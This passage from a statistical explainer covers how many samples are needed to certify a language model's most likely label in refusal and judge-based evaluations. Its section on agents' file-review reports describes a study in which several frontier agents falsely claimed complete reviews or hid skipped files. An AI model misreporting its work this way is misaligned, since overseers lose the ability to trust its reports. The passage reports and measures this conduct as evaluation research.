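samples on average. D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to any distribution with a different most probable label. For the running example, the nearest such distributions are arbitrarily close to a tie at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives D = 0.0253 and a minimum of 84 runs at α = 0.05. The earlier minimum of 26 was weaker because it required the rule to distinguish the true probabilities only from a copy with the top two swapped.

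PPR-1v1 is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that for any fixed set of label probabilities, the ratio of its average sample size to the lower bound approaches 1 as α approaches 0. The rule still needs extra samples to learn the margin and to allow for several rivals, but their number grows more slowly than ln(1/α). Because this result applies to extremely small α, it doesn't show that the rule is close to the lower bound at α = 0.05 or 0.01.

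The next table compares the lower bound with the average sample sizes that Jain and colleagues measured at α = 0.01. Under Shah and colleagues' original rule, sampling stops when the confidence interval for the leading label's probability no longer overlaps the interval for any other label. Jain and colleagues also adapted this rule to compare labels in pairs.

| Label probabilities | Lower bound | PPR-1v1 | Shah's rule, in pairs | Shah's original rule |
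|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then two at 0.25 | 88 | 218 | 1,158 | 1,344 |
| 0.2, then eight at 0.1 | 220 | 789 | 3,340 | 5,082 |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.12, then two at 0.1 | about 12,700 | 33,660 | 117,988 | 155,277 |

PPR-1v1 needed between a sixth and a fifth as many samples as the original rule, but still about 2.5 to 3.6 times the theoretical minimum. Comparing labels in pairs helped both methods, but the original rule remained far behind even in its pairwise form, so most of the improvement came from tighter confidence limits. Jain and colleagues also prove that PPR-1v1 never stops later than the pairwise version of the original rule on the same sequence of samples.

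These measurements also show that the approximate formula for the Martingale Majority Certificate is optimistic. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at α = 0.01, it predicts 111 samples, about half the number PPR-1v1 used. For the running example at α = 0.05, a rough calculation gives PPR-1v1 an average of about 240 runs, compared with 120 from the formula. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the average is about 5,200, compared with the formula's 2,040. An evaluator should budget for the larger figures.

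A fixed test with about 215 runs certifies refuse in the running example 90% of the time, so PPR-1v1 saves no runs on this prompt. Its advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess the margin beforehand. A fixed 215 runs would be far too many for an easy prompt and far too few for a near-tie.

### Easy prompts and near-ties

Older sequential methods need fewer samples but depend on an assumption about the margin. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses and stops when the data are sufficiently more probable under one than under the other. Suppose an evaluator is certain that one of two labels, "refuse" and "partly comply", is at least 5/3 times as probable as the other. The test then stops when one label is six votes ahead. It picks the wrong label at most 4.5% of the time and takes about 27 runs on average if the probabilities are 0.5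 and 0.3. But if the true ratio is only 1.1, it picks the wrong label 36% of the time.

Like the 1959 method, many later sequential selection procedures require the experimenter to assume a smallest ratio worth detecting. Jain and colleagues observed the consequences of such an assumption in a simulation of a computer network that checks calculations by majority vote. Wald's test assumed that at most 10% of the computers were dishonest. When the true share was higher, its error rate exceeded the allowed 0.5%, while the error rate of PPR-1v1 stayed within that limit. Wald's test did stop sooner, because it only had to account for shares up to 10%.

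Stopping early is most useful when many prompts have one dominant label. On the 68% of Larsen's prompts that got the same label all twenty times, PPR-1v1 would have stopped after nine runs. The average would then be at most 12.5 runs per prompt, even if every other prompt used all twenty. Using the saved runs on the other 32% would give those prompts about 43 runs each, which is still far too few to certify the most probable label for a prompt like the running example.

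Ota and colleagues found an even stronger case on ER-REASON, a set of clinical questions from emergency departments. The language model Qwen3-30B usually gave the same answer when asked a question repeatedly, and CITE certified at least 98% of the answers after an average of about twelve samples.

When the top labels are nearly tied, the required sample size still grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², so in practice sampling ends when the budget runs out. In the 26-label simulations of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, prompts with small margins used all 64 available samples. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for sampling under a fixed budget. The rule can stop early with an answer, use the whole budget and return the most common answer, or decline to answer because the budget appears too small. The paper's language-model experiments had only 16 stored answers per question, too few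 for the version with proven guarantees ever to certify an answer, so they used a looser version that was tuned on data and had no guarantee. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the looser version took 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight per question, but declined to answer 18.8% of the questions.

Some early-stopping rules give a weaker guarantee and can therefore stop sooner. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) studies when a system can stop sampling and still be sure of returning the same answer as a full vote of sixteen. On 2,000 sequences of answers to multiple-choice questions, its exact rule saved 28.4% of the calls to the model without changing any result. This is useful if the evaluator has already decided to trust the sixteen-sample vote. But the rule only predicts the winner of that vote, which may not be the model's most probable label if, for example, the vote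 would have split 9 to 7.

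## Small margins and ties in practice

When two labels are exactly tied for first place, such as when a model refuses and complies equally often, there is no winner to certify. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that no procedure that controls its error can reliably certify the tie either, even with unlimited samples.

### No procedure can certify a tie

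Suppose a procedure may be wrong at most 5% of the time, and a model refuses with probability 0.4, complies with probability 0.4 and partly complies with probability 0.2. If the first two probabilities were 0.4001 and 0.3999, there would be no tie, so the procedure could report a tie at most 5% of the time. For any fixed number of runs, a small enough shift in the label probabilities barely changes the probability of reporting a tie. The 5% limit applies however small the gap between the first two probabilities is, so it must also apply when they are exactly equal. This is true for any number of runs, so more data doesn't help.

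With a thousand runs and two labels, moving the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5001 and 0.4999 changes the probability of any result by less than a third of a percentage point, so the runs can barely distinguish a tie from a tiny lead. Enough samples can certify a clear lead. If "refuse" has probability 0.5 and "partly comply" has 0.3, for example, "refuse" stays ahead after any small change in the probabilities.

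Equal counts are not good evidence of an exact tie. Even when two labels are exactly tied, equal counts become rarer as the number of runs grows. Two labels with probability 0.5 each get equal counts in 18% of batches of twenty runs, but in only 2.5% of batches of a thousand.

An evaluator can still certify a weaker statement, that two probabilities differ by less than a stated tolerance. Xu and colleagues note that declaring a tolerance removes the impossibility. One method is to check that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05, which limits the chance of certifying wrongly to about 5%. If the labels are exactly tied at 0.4 each, this method needs about 3,460 runs for a 90% chance of success, by the normal approximation. With a tolerance of 0.1, it needs about 870. Certifying that two labels are within 0.05 of each other therefore takes about as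 many runs as certifying a lead of 0.05.

### An experiment with known margins

Xu and colleagues study AI agents that have failed partway through a task. The evaluator restores the saved state and tries three recovery actions: retrying, verifying the current result or replacing the agent. Each action's score is its success rate minus a charge for its cost. With m actions and n executions of each, the paper's rule certifies an action if its observed score is ahead of every other action's by more than

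2√(ln(2m/α)/(2n)).

Otherwise, it abstains. The paper tested this rule on simulated outcomes with a known gap between the best action and the next, using an error allowance of 0.05. The table gives the lead the rule requires and the share of 360,000 simulated comparisons that produced a correct certificate.

| Executions per action | Required lead | Certified, gap 0.40 | Certified, gap 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
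| 32 | 0.55 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 40.5% | 1 comparison |
| 128 | 0.27 | 97.9% | 0 |
| 256 | 0.19 | 100% | 7 comparisons |
| 512 | 0.14 | 100% | 136 comparisons (0.04%) |

None of the certificates was false. The experiment samples each action separately, so these counts are per action, and 128 executions of each of three actions make 384 in total. An evaluation that sorts outputs into labels doesn't need separate runs for each label, because every run adds to the evidence about all of them.

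The result for the small gap depends partly on the rule. The rule is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time but makes no errors in the simulations, so it is stricter than necessary. Label probabilities of 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26 also have a margin of 0.06. For these, the normal approximation suggests that a binomial test of the winner against the runner-up would certify the first label in roughly a third of batches of 512 runs. That is far more than the earlier 0.04%, but raising the chance of certification to 90% would take about 2,150 runs.

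Xu and colleagues write that gaps of 5 to 10 percentage points are typical in experiments on agent recovery. In a pilot with twelve saved failures and 32 executions per action, one comparison passed on its own, but none passed after correction for the number of comparisons.

Evaluators who can't collect enough samples to certify a winner sometimes check whether independent repeats pick the same one. The paper's main experiment shows how ties can make this check misleading. The experiment used twelve failed tasks from RecoveryBench, a benchmark of agents recovering from mistakes, and ran each task's three recovery actions eight times with each of three GPT-5.6 models. With one execution per action, two independent rounds picked the same set of best actions 85.4% of the time for Luna, one of the models, yet the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of further attempts. In every matching pair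 of rounds, all three actions had failed, so they tied at zero both times. With four executions per action, agreement fell to 66.7% while the success rate stayed at 1.4%.

Every sample has one of the labels, so the labels can't all tie at zero. Agreement between small batches is still a poor substitute for a test, because it doesn't limit the chance that the most frequent label in both batches is the wrong one.

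### Margins in a refusal study

The October 2026 version of Larsen's refusal study gives more detail on how common small margins are. It ran each of its 876 prompts twenty times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A single judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the responses used to compare the four models. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

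A prompt that changes label once in twenty runs still has a wide margin, so this range overstates the number of hard cases. In Larsen's data, about 90% to 94% of prompts for each model got the same label at least fifteen times out of twenty. A split of 15 to 5 has a p-value of 0.041 in the binomial test, so the test would have certified the most common label for nine prompts in ten if the twenty runs had been independent draws at a single temperature.

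The remaining prompts are not spread evenly over subjects. For 112 requests involving copyrighted material, the most common label had an average share of 57%, and 89% of the requests had no label reaching sixteen of twenty. None of the fifteen prompts about self-harm was this divided. Larsen suggests that models respond less consistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. These category figures are rough because Larsen assigned the categories by keyword. They imply about 132 divided prompts in three categories alone, more than the study reports for any one model across all categories.

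Larsen ran one request for harmful instructions 20 times and got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. The apparent margin between the top two labels is 0.05. If that were the true margin, the basic Hoeffding formula would require 2,952 runs, nearly 150 times as many, for the vote to be right 95% of the time. The binomial test would need about 3,570 runs to have a 90% chance of certifying the leading label.

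The true margin could easily be different, since a 95% confidence interval for the difference between partly comply and comply runs from about −0.35 to 0.45 by the normal approximation. The data are compatible with a wide lead for either label, which a few dozen or a few hundred runs would reveal, or with a lead too small to detect in practice. Twenty runs are too few even to rule out refuse as the most probable label, since a 9 to 3 split between partly comply and refuse has a p-value of 0.15.

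### What three samples per prompt establish

In the conclusion, Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for 95% reliability. The abstract's advice is more cautious, ranging from one sample at temperature 0 to ten when an evaluation pools several temperatures. Both recommendations are based on the agreement rates discussed earlier, which come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the pooled analysis, three runs drawn from a prompt's twenty had the same most common label as all twenty in 95.1% of cases.

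The 68% of prompts that received a single label in all twenty runs always agree, so all of the 4.9% disagreement comes from the other 32%, where three samples gave a different label about 15% of the time. The rate was higher still on the hardest 14.3% of prompts, where no label reached sixteen of twenty. On an easier prompt with a 16-to-4 split, three draws miss the leading label at most 8.8% of the time. Even if they missed that often on every easier prompt with mixed labels, they would have to miss on at least 23% of the hardest prompts to produce the 4.9% average.

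For the prompt with counts of 3, 9 and 8, the most common label among three draws matches the leading label only 48% of the time if ties are broken at random. The leading label is ahead by just one vote, so even a match is weak evidence of which label the model gives most often.

The figures for a single temperature have a weaker reference because Larsen had only five runs per prompt at each temperature. The comparison is therefore between three runs and all five, which include those three. At temperature 1.0, the three-run and five-run results agreed 94.8% of the time.

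Three samples can't produce a certificate for any prompt, because the binomial test requires at least six identical labels. Larsen's advice is reasonable for an evaluator who wants to reduce noise in an average over hundreds of prompts. It doesn't support a claim about a particular prompt, and such a claim would be most useful for the prompts where three samples fail most often.

### Narrow leads among agents' reports

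Small margins also occur with current frontier models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review large sets of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. Each run received one of four labels: the agent opened every file, or it missed some and admitted this (admission), didn't mention it (omission), or falsely claimed a complete review (explicit overclaim).

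Eleven of the twelve models had 100 runs each, twenty on each of five tasks. Treating the runs as independent allows a binomial test on the pooled counts. The most probable label is then the one with the highest average probability over the five tasks. The table shows six models.

| Model | Leading label | Runner-up | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | Omission, 54 | Admission, 20 | under 0.001 |
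| Claude Sonnet 5 | Explicit overclaim, 48 | All files touched, 25 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Omission, 46 | Explicit overclaim, 28 | 0.047 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Explicit overclaim, 44 | Omission, 31 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | All files touched, 39 | Explicit overclaim, 36 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | All files touched, 43 | Explicit overclaim, 42 | 1.00 |

The test certifies a label for only the first three of these models, and for none of the six not shown. If Qwen3.8-27B's true margin were 0.01, as its counts suggest, the basic Hoeffding formula for four labels would require about 82,000 runs, each a long session in which an agent reads hundreds of files.

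None of this undermines the paper's main findings, which concern how often each behaviour occurs. Qwen3.8-27B explicitly overclaimed in 42% of its runs, which is a serious rate whether or not it is the highest of the four. But a summary that gave only the most common label would describe Qwen3.8-27B as an agent that touches every file because of one run.

### Repeated verdicts from the same judge

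Some of the variation in labels comes from the judge model, which may give different verdicts when it reads the same output twice. The judge therefore has a most probable verdict for each output. Two studies from 2026 measured how often verdicts change and found very different rates.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, kept the answers of ten models fixed and had judges compare each answer with a reference model's answer. The judge could prefer either answer or declare a tie. Ayyagari repeated every comparison ten times at temperature 0. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its largest tests contained 5,000 comparisons from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 8,050 from AlpacaEval 2.

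On Arena-Hard, two repeats of the same comparison gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time. Only 12.5% of comparisons ever received more than one verdict, and on those, about 40% of pairs of repeats disagreed. The corresponding AlpacaEval figures were similar, at 5.3%, 13.5% and 39%.

These figures imply that ten verdicts are enough to certify the judge's usual verdict in about 91% of the comparisons on Arena-Hard, if the repeats are independent. The 87.5% of comparisons with ten identical verdicts pass the binomial test. About a quarter of the others split 9 to 1, which also passes, with a p-value of 0.021. A split of 8 to 2 or closer fails, so the test would leave the remaining 9% undecided.

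Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more stable. Its verdicts differed between repeats only 0.13% of the time on Arena-Hard, which implies that fewer than one comparison in 200 ever changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least stable of the four judges on the two paired-comparison benchmarks. Its verdicts differed 5.2% of the time on Arena-Hard and 9.7% on AlpacaEval. Ayyagari concludes that stability is a property of each judge.

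The paper's pilot suggests that a judge's stability also depends on how close the compared answers are. On 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku compared answers from two related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and its verdicts differed 2.9% of the time, about twenty times the rate in the main test, where the reference answers came from an early version of GPT-4. The pilot also collected verdicts in a different format, so closeness may not explain the whole difference. A judge's stability on one set of comparisons is therefore a weak guide to its stability on another. Ayyagari did nothing to stop the cloud service from reusing stored results, so the true rates could be higher than measured.

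For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) deliberately chose close comparisons, using 29 questions that each had two good answers. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged every pair fifty times at temperature 1.0. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one for that question. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and verdicts were unanimous on about three questions in ten. For each judge, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the most common one on eight of the 29 questions.

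The two studies define a flip differently. Ayyagari counts disagreements between pairs of repeats, while Yagubyan counts departures from the most common verdict. If one verdict in ten departs from the most common one, two repeats disagree 18% of the time, so Yagubyan's average flip rate would be even higher by Ayyagari's measure. Much of the gap between the studies probably comes from temperature. At temperature 0, Yagubyan's average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, although one question still split evenly. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers, which can add flips if a judge favours the answer in one position.

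In Yagubyan's most extreme case, 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one. The most common verdict therefore appeared 22 times out of 50, and the other two possible verdicts shared the remaining 28. Even if they were split equally, a lead of 22 to 14 has a p-value of about 0.24, so fifty samples aren't enough to establish which verdict this judge is most likely to return.

Yagubyan reports that eleven votes recover the most common verdict among fifty 95% of the time. Like Larsen's figure for three samples, this is an average over easy and hard cases, measured against a reference that includes the same votes. On the fifteen harder questions, fifteen votes reached only 90% agreement, and fifty were not enough for 95%. According to the abstract, high-variance questions need fifteen votes for 95% agreement, but the paper's table gives that number for 90%.

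Larsen's data include a direct check of the judge in a refusal evaluation. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to each of 643 prompts, and the Claude judge gave mixed labels for one of those prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine. The judge therefore caused the label changes on at least nine of the 81 prompts where Qwen's label changed at that temperature.

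If the judge labels the same output inconsistently, repeating the judgement and taking the most common verdict reduces this noise. But ten verdicts on one response still provide only one sample of the model's behaviour.

### What to report when no label wins

If the data do not certify a label, an evaluator can abstain, report several labels, accept a label within a stated tolerance, merge labels or take more samples. The table shows each option for Larsen's prompt with 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers, again on the assumption that the twenty runs are independent. Except in the tolerance row, the numbers in the last column are calculated as if the true probabilities equaled the observed shares.

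| Option | Result with twenty runs | Runs for a clearer result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | No label named | None |
| Report every label still in contention | All three | About 43 to exclude refuse |
| Accept a label within 0.2 of the highest | Too few runs for the guarantee | 185 |
| Count partial answers as compliance | Comply certified, 17 to 3 | None |
| Count partial answers as refusal | Undecided, 12 to 8 | About 260 |
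| Keep three labels and take more samples | Undecided, 9 to 8 | About 3,570 |

Abstaining preserves the error guarantee, but someone still has to decide what happens to the model or the prompt. They should set this default before the data come in, or they may treat an undecided result in whatever way is most convenient. Xu and colleagues include such a default in their rule for releasing an action. If wrongly promoting an action causes a greater loss than wrongly holding it back, the choice with the smallest worst-case loss is to promote it only when every possibility consistent with the evidence supports doing so.

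**Reporting several labels** takes more than twenty runs for this prompt. If the observed shares stayed the same, Painsky's rule for large samples would drop "refuse" after about 43 runs and keep the other two labels. The evaluator could then report with 95% confidence that the most probable label is "partly comply" or "comply". This result would not certify a tie, because one of the two labels may be much more probable than the other.

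A tolerance helps if the evaluator uses it to define which answers are acceptable. The 185 runs in the table are enough for the good-selection guarantee described earlier. That guarantee is better suited to predicting outputs than to choosing between labels that require different actions.

Applying a tolerance to the observed results without allowing for sampling error doesn't make them stable. Xu and colleagues tried this in a separate set of planning tasks, with four executions per action. They kept every action whose average score was within 5% of the scoring range from the best, and checked whether two rounds kept the same set. Agreement rose from 8.3% to 25% in one group of 24 tasks but fell from 16.7% to 12.5% in another. The success rate of the chosen actions hardly changed in either group. Agreement probably stayed low because the tolerance creates a new cut-off, and actions about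 5% behind the best can fall on either side of it by chance, even though those closer to the best no longer do.

Merging labels can settle a case without new data. Across Larsen's four models, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label under the three-way scale. This fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusal. The share of prompts with no label reaching 16 of 20 fell from 10.2% to 5.3% and 4.8%, respectively, so merging to two labels resolved about half of these divided prompts.

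Merging labels changes the question being tested, and the choice of which labels to merge can determine which label leads. In the file-review study, Smyth and colleagues combine omissions and explicit overclaims into a category of misleading reports. With three labels instead of four, the binomial test certifies a label for six of the twelve models, up from three. But the leading label for Qwen3.8-27B changes from "all files touched" to "misleading", by 47 to 43, and GLM-5.3-Flash ends in a tie at 40 each.

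In Claude Opus 5's 100 runs, "all files touched" is the most common of the four labels, with 39 runs. But if the evaluator merges the other three, which are all kinds of incomplete review, "incomplete" wins by 61 to 39, with a p-value of 0.035. An evaluator can defend merging labels if they lead to the same action and the evaluator chose to merge them before seeing the counts.

More samples are worthwhile if the margin is moderate, but the evaluator can't tell from the first twenty runs whether it is. A sensible plan is to set a limit on runs based on the smallest margin that matters, and to abstain if the top label is still undecided at that limit. This can still require many runs. For Qwen3 8B, 88 of Larsen's 876 prompts had no label that appeared in at least fifteen of twenty runs. The binomial test needs up to about 1,070 runs per prompt for a 90% chance of detecting a margin of 0.1.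 Running all 88 prompts that many times would take about 94,000 runs, more than five times the 17,520 in the original test of that model. Most prompts with even smaller margins would remain undecided.

Lowering the temperature takes less compute and makes most labels agree. In Larsen's study, an average of 19.4% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature 1.0, compared with 7.8% at temperature 0. However, a certificate obtained at temperature 0 may not hold at the temperature the model's users get.

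## Dependent samples, judge errors and many prompts at once

An evaluator can certify a margin of 0.1 among three labels with 738 samples if the samples are independent, the judge labels each one correctly and the evaluator issues only one certificate. Each of these assumptions can fail on its own. Some failures mean the evaluator needs more samples, while others make the certificate wrong.

### Prompts from one template

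Evaluators often write a few dozen templates and fill in each one several ways. Ten questions may differ only in the dangerous substance they name, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that real benchmarks contain many such families of prompts, so the number of prompts overstates how much information they carry.

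To see by how much, suppose the items come in groups of m. As before, an item scores +1 for the top label, −1 for the rival and 0 for anything else. Let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between the scores of two items from the same group. This correlation is 0 if the items are independent and 1 if they always score the same. The sum of the m scores in a group has variance

mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

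since each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of items adds ρσ². The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the *design effect*. Dividing the number of items by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent samples that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 738 items count as about 199. By the basic Hoeffding formula, 199 samples are enough for a margin of about 0.19, not 0.1. An effective size of 738 would take about 2,730 items.

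Ignoring the groups also invalidates the error guarantee. If two labels are equally common in the population, any certificate is false, and the binomial test should issue one at most 5% of the time. With a design effect of 3.7, it issues one about 31% of the time, because the standard deviation of the lead is almost twice what it would be with independent samples.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for correlation within groups of related questions, using scores from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88. Squaring that gives a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions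 about 588 passages, the factor was 3.05, so the effective sample size was about 1,000. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10.

Kaur warns that the effective sample size describes the variance and that putting it into a formula for independent samples is only a rough method. Standard errors adjusted for groups have problems too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small evaluations with grouped questions, and of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

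A safer method is to count templates instead of items. If the evaluator draws templates independently, each template's average score is one independent observation between −1 and +1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the number of templates, however correlated the items within a template are. A margin of 0.1 requires 738 templates, but one item from each is enough.

### Why more runs cannot replace more prompts

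Repeated runs of one prompt also form a group if the claim is about a population of prompts. With r runs on each of M prompts, the effective sample size is Mr/(1 + (r − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the share of the variance due to differences between prompts. As r grows, this approaches M/ρ and never exceeds it.

Miller works through an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The correlation between runs on the same question is then one third. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half. More runs can reduce it by at most two thirds, which is equivalent to tripling the number of questions.

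The ceiling is lower when the prompt largely determines the label, as it often does for refusals. With 200 prompts and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size can't exceed 250. Running the same prompts more times therefore can't bring it to 738, but each new prompt drawn from the population adds a full independent sample.

A slight correlation across a whole evaluation has the same effect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) studies the case in which all judgments belong to one group. Reaching an effective size of n₀ then takes

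n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ)

judgments, which grows without limit as n₀ρ approaches 1. With a correlation of only 0.01, an effective size of 50 takes 99 judgments, 90 takes 891, and 100 is out of reach. The paper found almost no such problem in data from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, because few of the prompts recur. There, small margins were the main reason that comparisons needed so many judgments.

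None of this affects a certificate for one fixed prompt, where every run counts as a sample. An evaluation report therefore has to state whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts were flagged in a test with five responses per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

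### Judge errors that shrink the margin

Suppose there are two labels and the judge mislabels a fraction η of outputs, whichever label is correct. The judge then reports the top label with probability p1(1 − η) + p2η and the other with probability p2(1 − η) + p1η. The difference is the margin the evaluator can observe:

visible margin = (1 − 2η)Δ.

Errors at a rate η multiply the number of samples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², because that number grows as one over the square of the margin. With an error rate of 10%, the factor is about 1.56, and the Hoeffding count for two labels and a margin of 0.1 rises from 600 to 937. The factor is 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 25 at 40%, and at 50% the labels carry no information.

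If the judge's errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, the visible margin with K labels is (1 − ηK/(K − 1))Δ. For three labels and an error rate of 10%, the number of samples needed rises by a factor of 1.38. In both cases the most probable label still has the highest observed probability, so the certificate remains valid, but the evaluator needs more samples.

### Judge errors that reverse the winner

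Judge errors that mostly go one way can change which label appears most probable. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making models that process audio refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human annotators on 500 outputs. The judge called 43 of 314 safe outputs unsafe (13.7%), but only 3 of 186 unsafe outputs safe (1.6%). It tended to flag harmless content when the topic was alarming.

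Imagine a judge with these error rates and a model whose outputs are safe 55% of the time. The judge would call an output safe with probability

0.55 × 0.863 + 0.45 × 0.016 = 0.482,

and unsafe with probability 0.518. The true margin is 0.10 in favour of safe, but the visible margin is 0.036 in favour of unsafe. The binomial test would wrongly certify "unsafe" in about 4% of evaluations with 100 samples, 20% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. With an error-free judge, 1,000 samples would correctly certify "safe" about 88% of the time.

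This judge makes "unsafe" the winner whenever the true share of safe outputs is between 50% and 57%. *SARSteer* describes the bias as conservative because it makes models look more dangerous than they are. A judge that missed harmful content at the same rate would instead certify "safe" for some models whose outputs are mostly unsafe.

Human labels can help to correct the bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two properties of a judge: its sensitivity q1, the probability that it accepts a correct response, and its specificity q0, the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If the true share of correct responses is θ, the judge accepts a share θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Solving for θ gives

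θ = (share accepted + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

If "safe" counts as "correct", the example has q1 = 0.863 and q0 = 0.984, and the formula turns 0.482 back into 0.55. But the evaluator must estimate q0 and q1 from human-labelled outputs, and judging more outputs does not make those estimates more accurate. With the 500 human labels from *SARSteer*, the normal approximation gives an uncertainty of about 0.05 in the corrected margin near a tie, even with unlimited judged outputs, so certifying a smaller margin would take more human labels.

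The correction also depends on measuring the judge's errors on outputs from the model being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines sharing one set of human labels among several models. If the judge's error rates differ between models, the corrected comparison can favor the wrong model with high apparent certainty. Fiedler found such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

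Asking the judge repeatedly averages out the instability described earlier, but it doesn't remove a bias of this kind, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, with ten judgments of each item under each of three prompts. The models judged whether an answer was correct, and human labels were available for comparison. On the main set of items, the correlation between repeated judgments of one item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

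In the study's simulations with independent errors, a vote of ten judgments classified 99.6% of items correctly, compared with 86.3% for a single judgment. When the errors had a correlation of 0.90, both figures were 86.5%. The smallest model in the study accepted 78.6% of wrong answers. Even with independent errors, a majority vote of nine such judgments would accept about 97% of wrong answers, because voting makes an error more frequent when the judge makes it more than half the time.

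### Certificates for hundreds of prompts

An evaluator who certifies 500 prompts at α = 0.05 each can expect up to 25 false certificates. The expected number is that high only if every prompt is exactly tied. False certificates are very rare on prompts with a clear winner.

The risk is concentrated in prompts where two labels are nearly tied. If 100 of the 500 prompts are like this, the test will certify a label for about five of them, and about half of those labels will be wrong. An evaluator who then looks through the results for surprising cases is likely to pick out some of the wrong ones.

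The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error allowance by the number of prompts. Testing each of the 500 prompts at 0.0001 keeps the chance of even one false certificate within 5%, whether or not the prompts are related. For three labels, the Hoeffding count grows by a factor of

ln(2/0.0001)/ln(2/0.05) = 9.90/3.69 ≈ 2.7,

which raises it from 738 to 1,981 runs per prompt at a margin of 0.1. For the binomial test, the increase is similar. In the running example, with label probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a 90% chance of a certificate takes about 530 runs instead of 206 by the normal approximation. If all 500 prompts were like that one, the evaluation would need about 264,000 runs.

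Prompts on which the model almost always behaves the same way still need few samples. The binomial test needs 15 identical labels instead of six, and PPR-1v1, the sequential rule that compares labels in pairs, needs 19 instead of nine. With twenty runs and two observed labels, a split of 19 to 1 still passes, but 18 to 2 does not. The number of samples needed per prompt grows only logarithmically with the number of prompts. Going from 500 to 5,000 prompts raises the Hoeffding count for each by 23%.

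An evaluator may accept a few false certificates if they make up a small share of the total. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of certificates that are false at or below 5% if the prompts' samples are independent. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/500, then certifies the k prompts with the smallest p-values. For example, if 350 prompts have p-values of 0.035 or less, it certifies all 350. This guarantee is enough for a summary such as "the model usually refuses on these prompts", but not for a claim about one prompt picked from the list, which the Bonferroni correction does cover.

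### Dividing a budget between items and repeats

For one prompt's most probable label, every run should go to that prompt. For the most common label in a population, the best plan is one run on each of as many prompts as possible, provided new prompts cost nothing. If a new prompt costs as much as c runs, minimizing the variance for a given budget gives

runs per prompt = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

If writing a prompt costs as much as 25 runs, the best number of runs per prompt is five when the correlation is 0.5 and between two and three when it is 0.8.

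A similar choice arises when the labels used to score classifiers may be wrong. Benchmark designers often collect several labels per item and take a majority vote. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, for finding the more accurate of two classifiers, it is better to collect one label each for more items when the budget is large enough.

Hoeffding's inequality shows why. If each label is correct with probability q, a vote of three multiplies the visible gap between the classifiers by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. A gap 1.5 times as wide needs 1/2.25 as many items, but each item now needs three labels, so the total number of labels rises by at least a third. When q is 0.75, it rises by 59%. The visible margin of a two-label evaluation with symmetric judge errors has the same form, so judging more outputs once is again better than judging fewer outputs three times,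 as long as new outputs are easy to generate.

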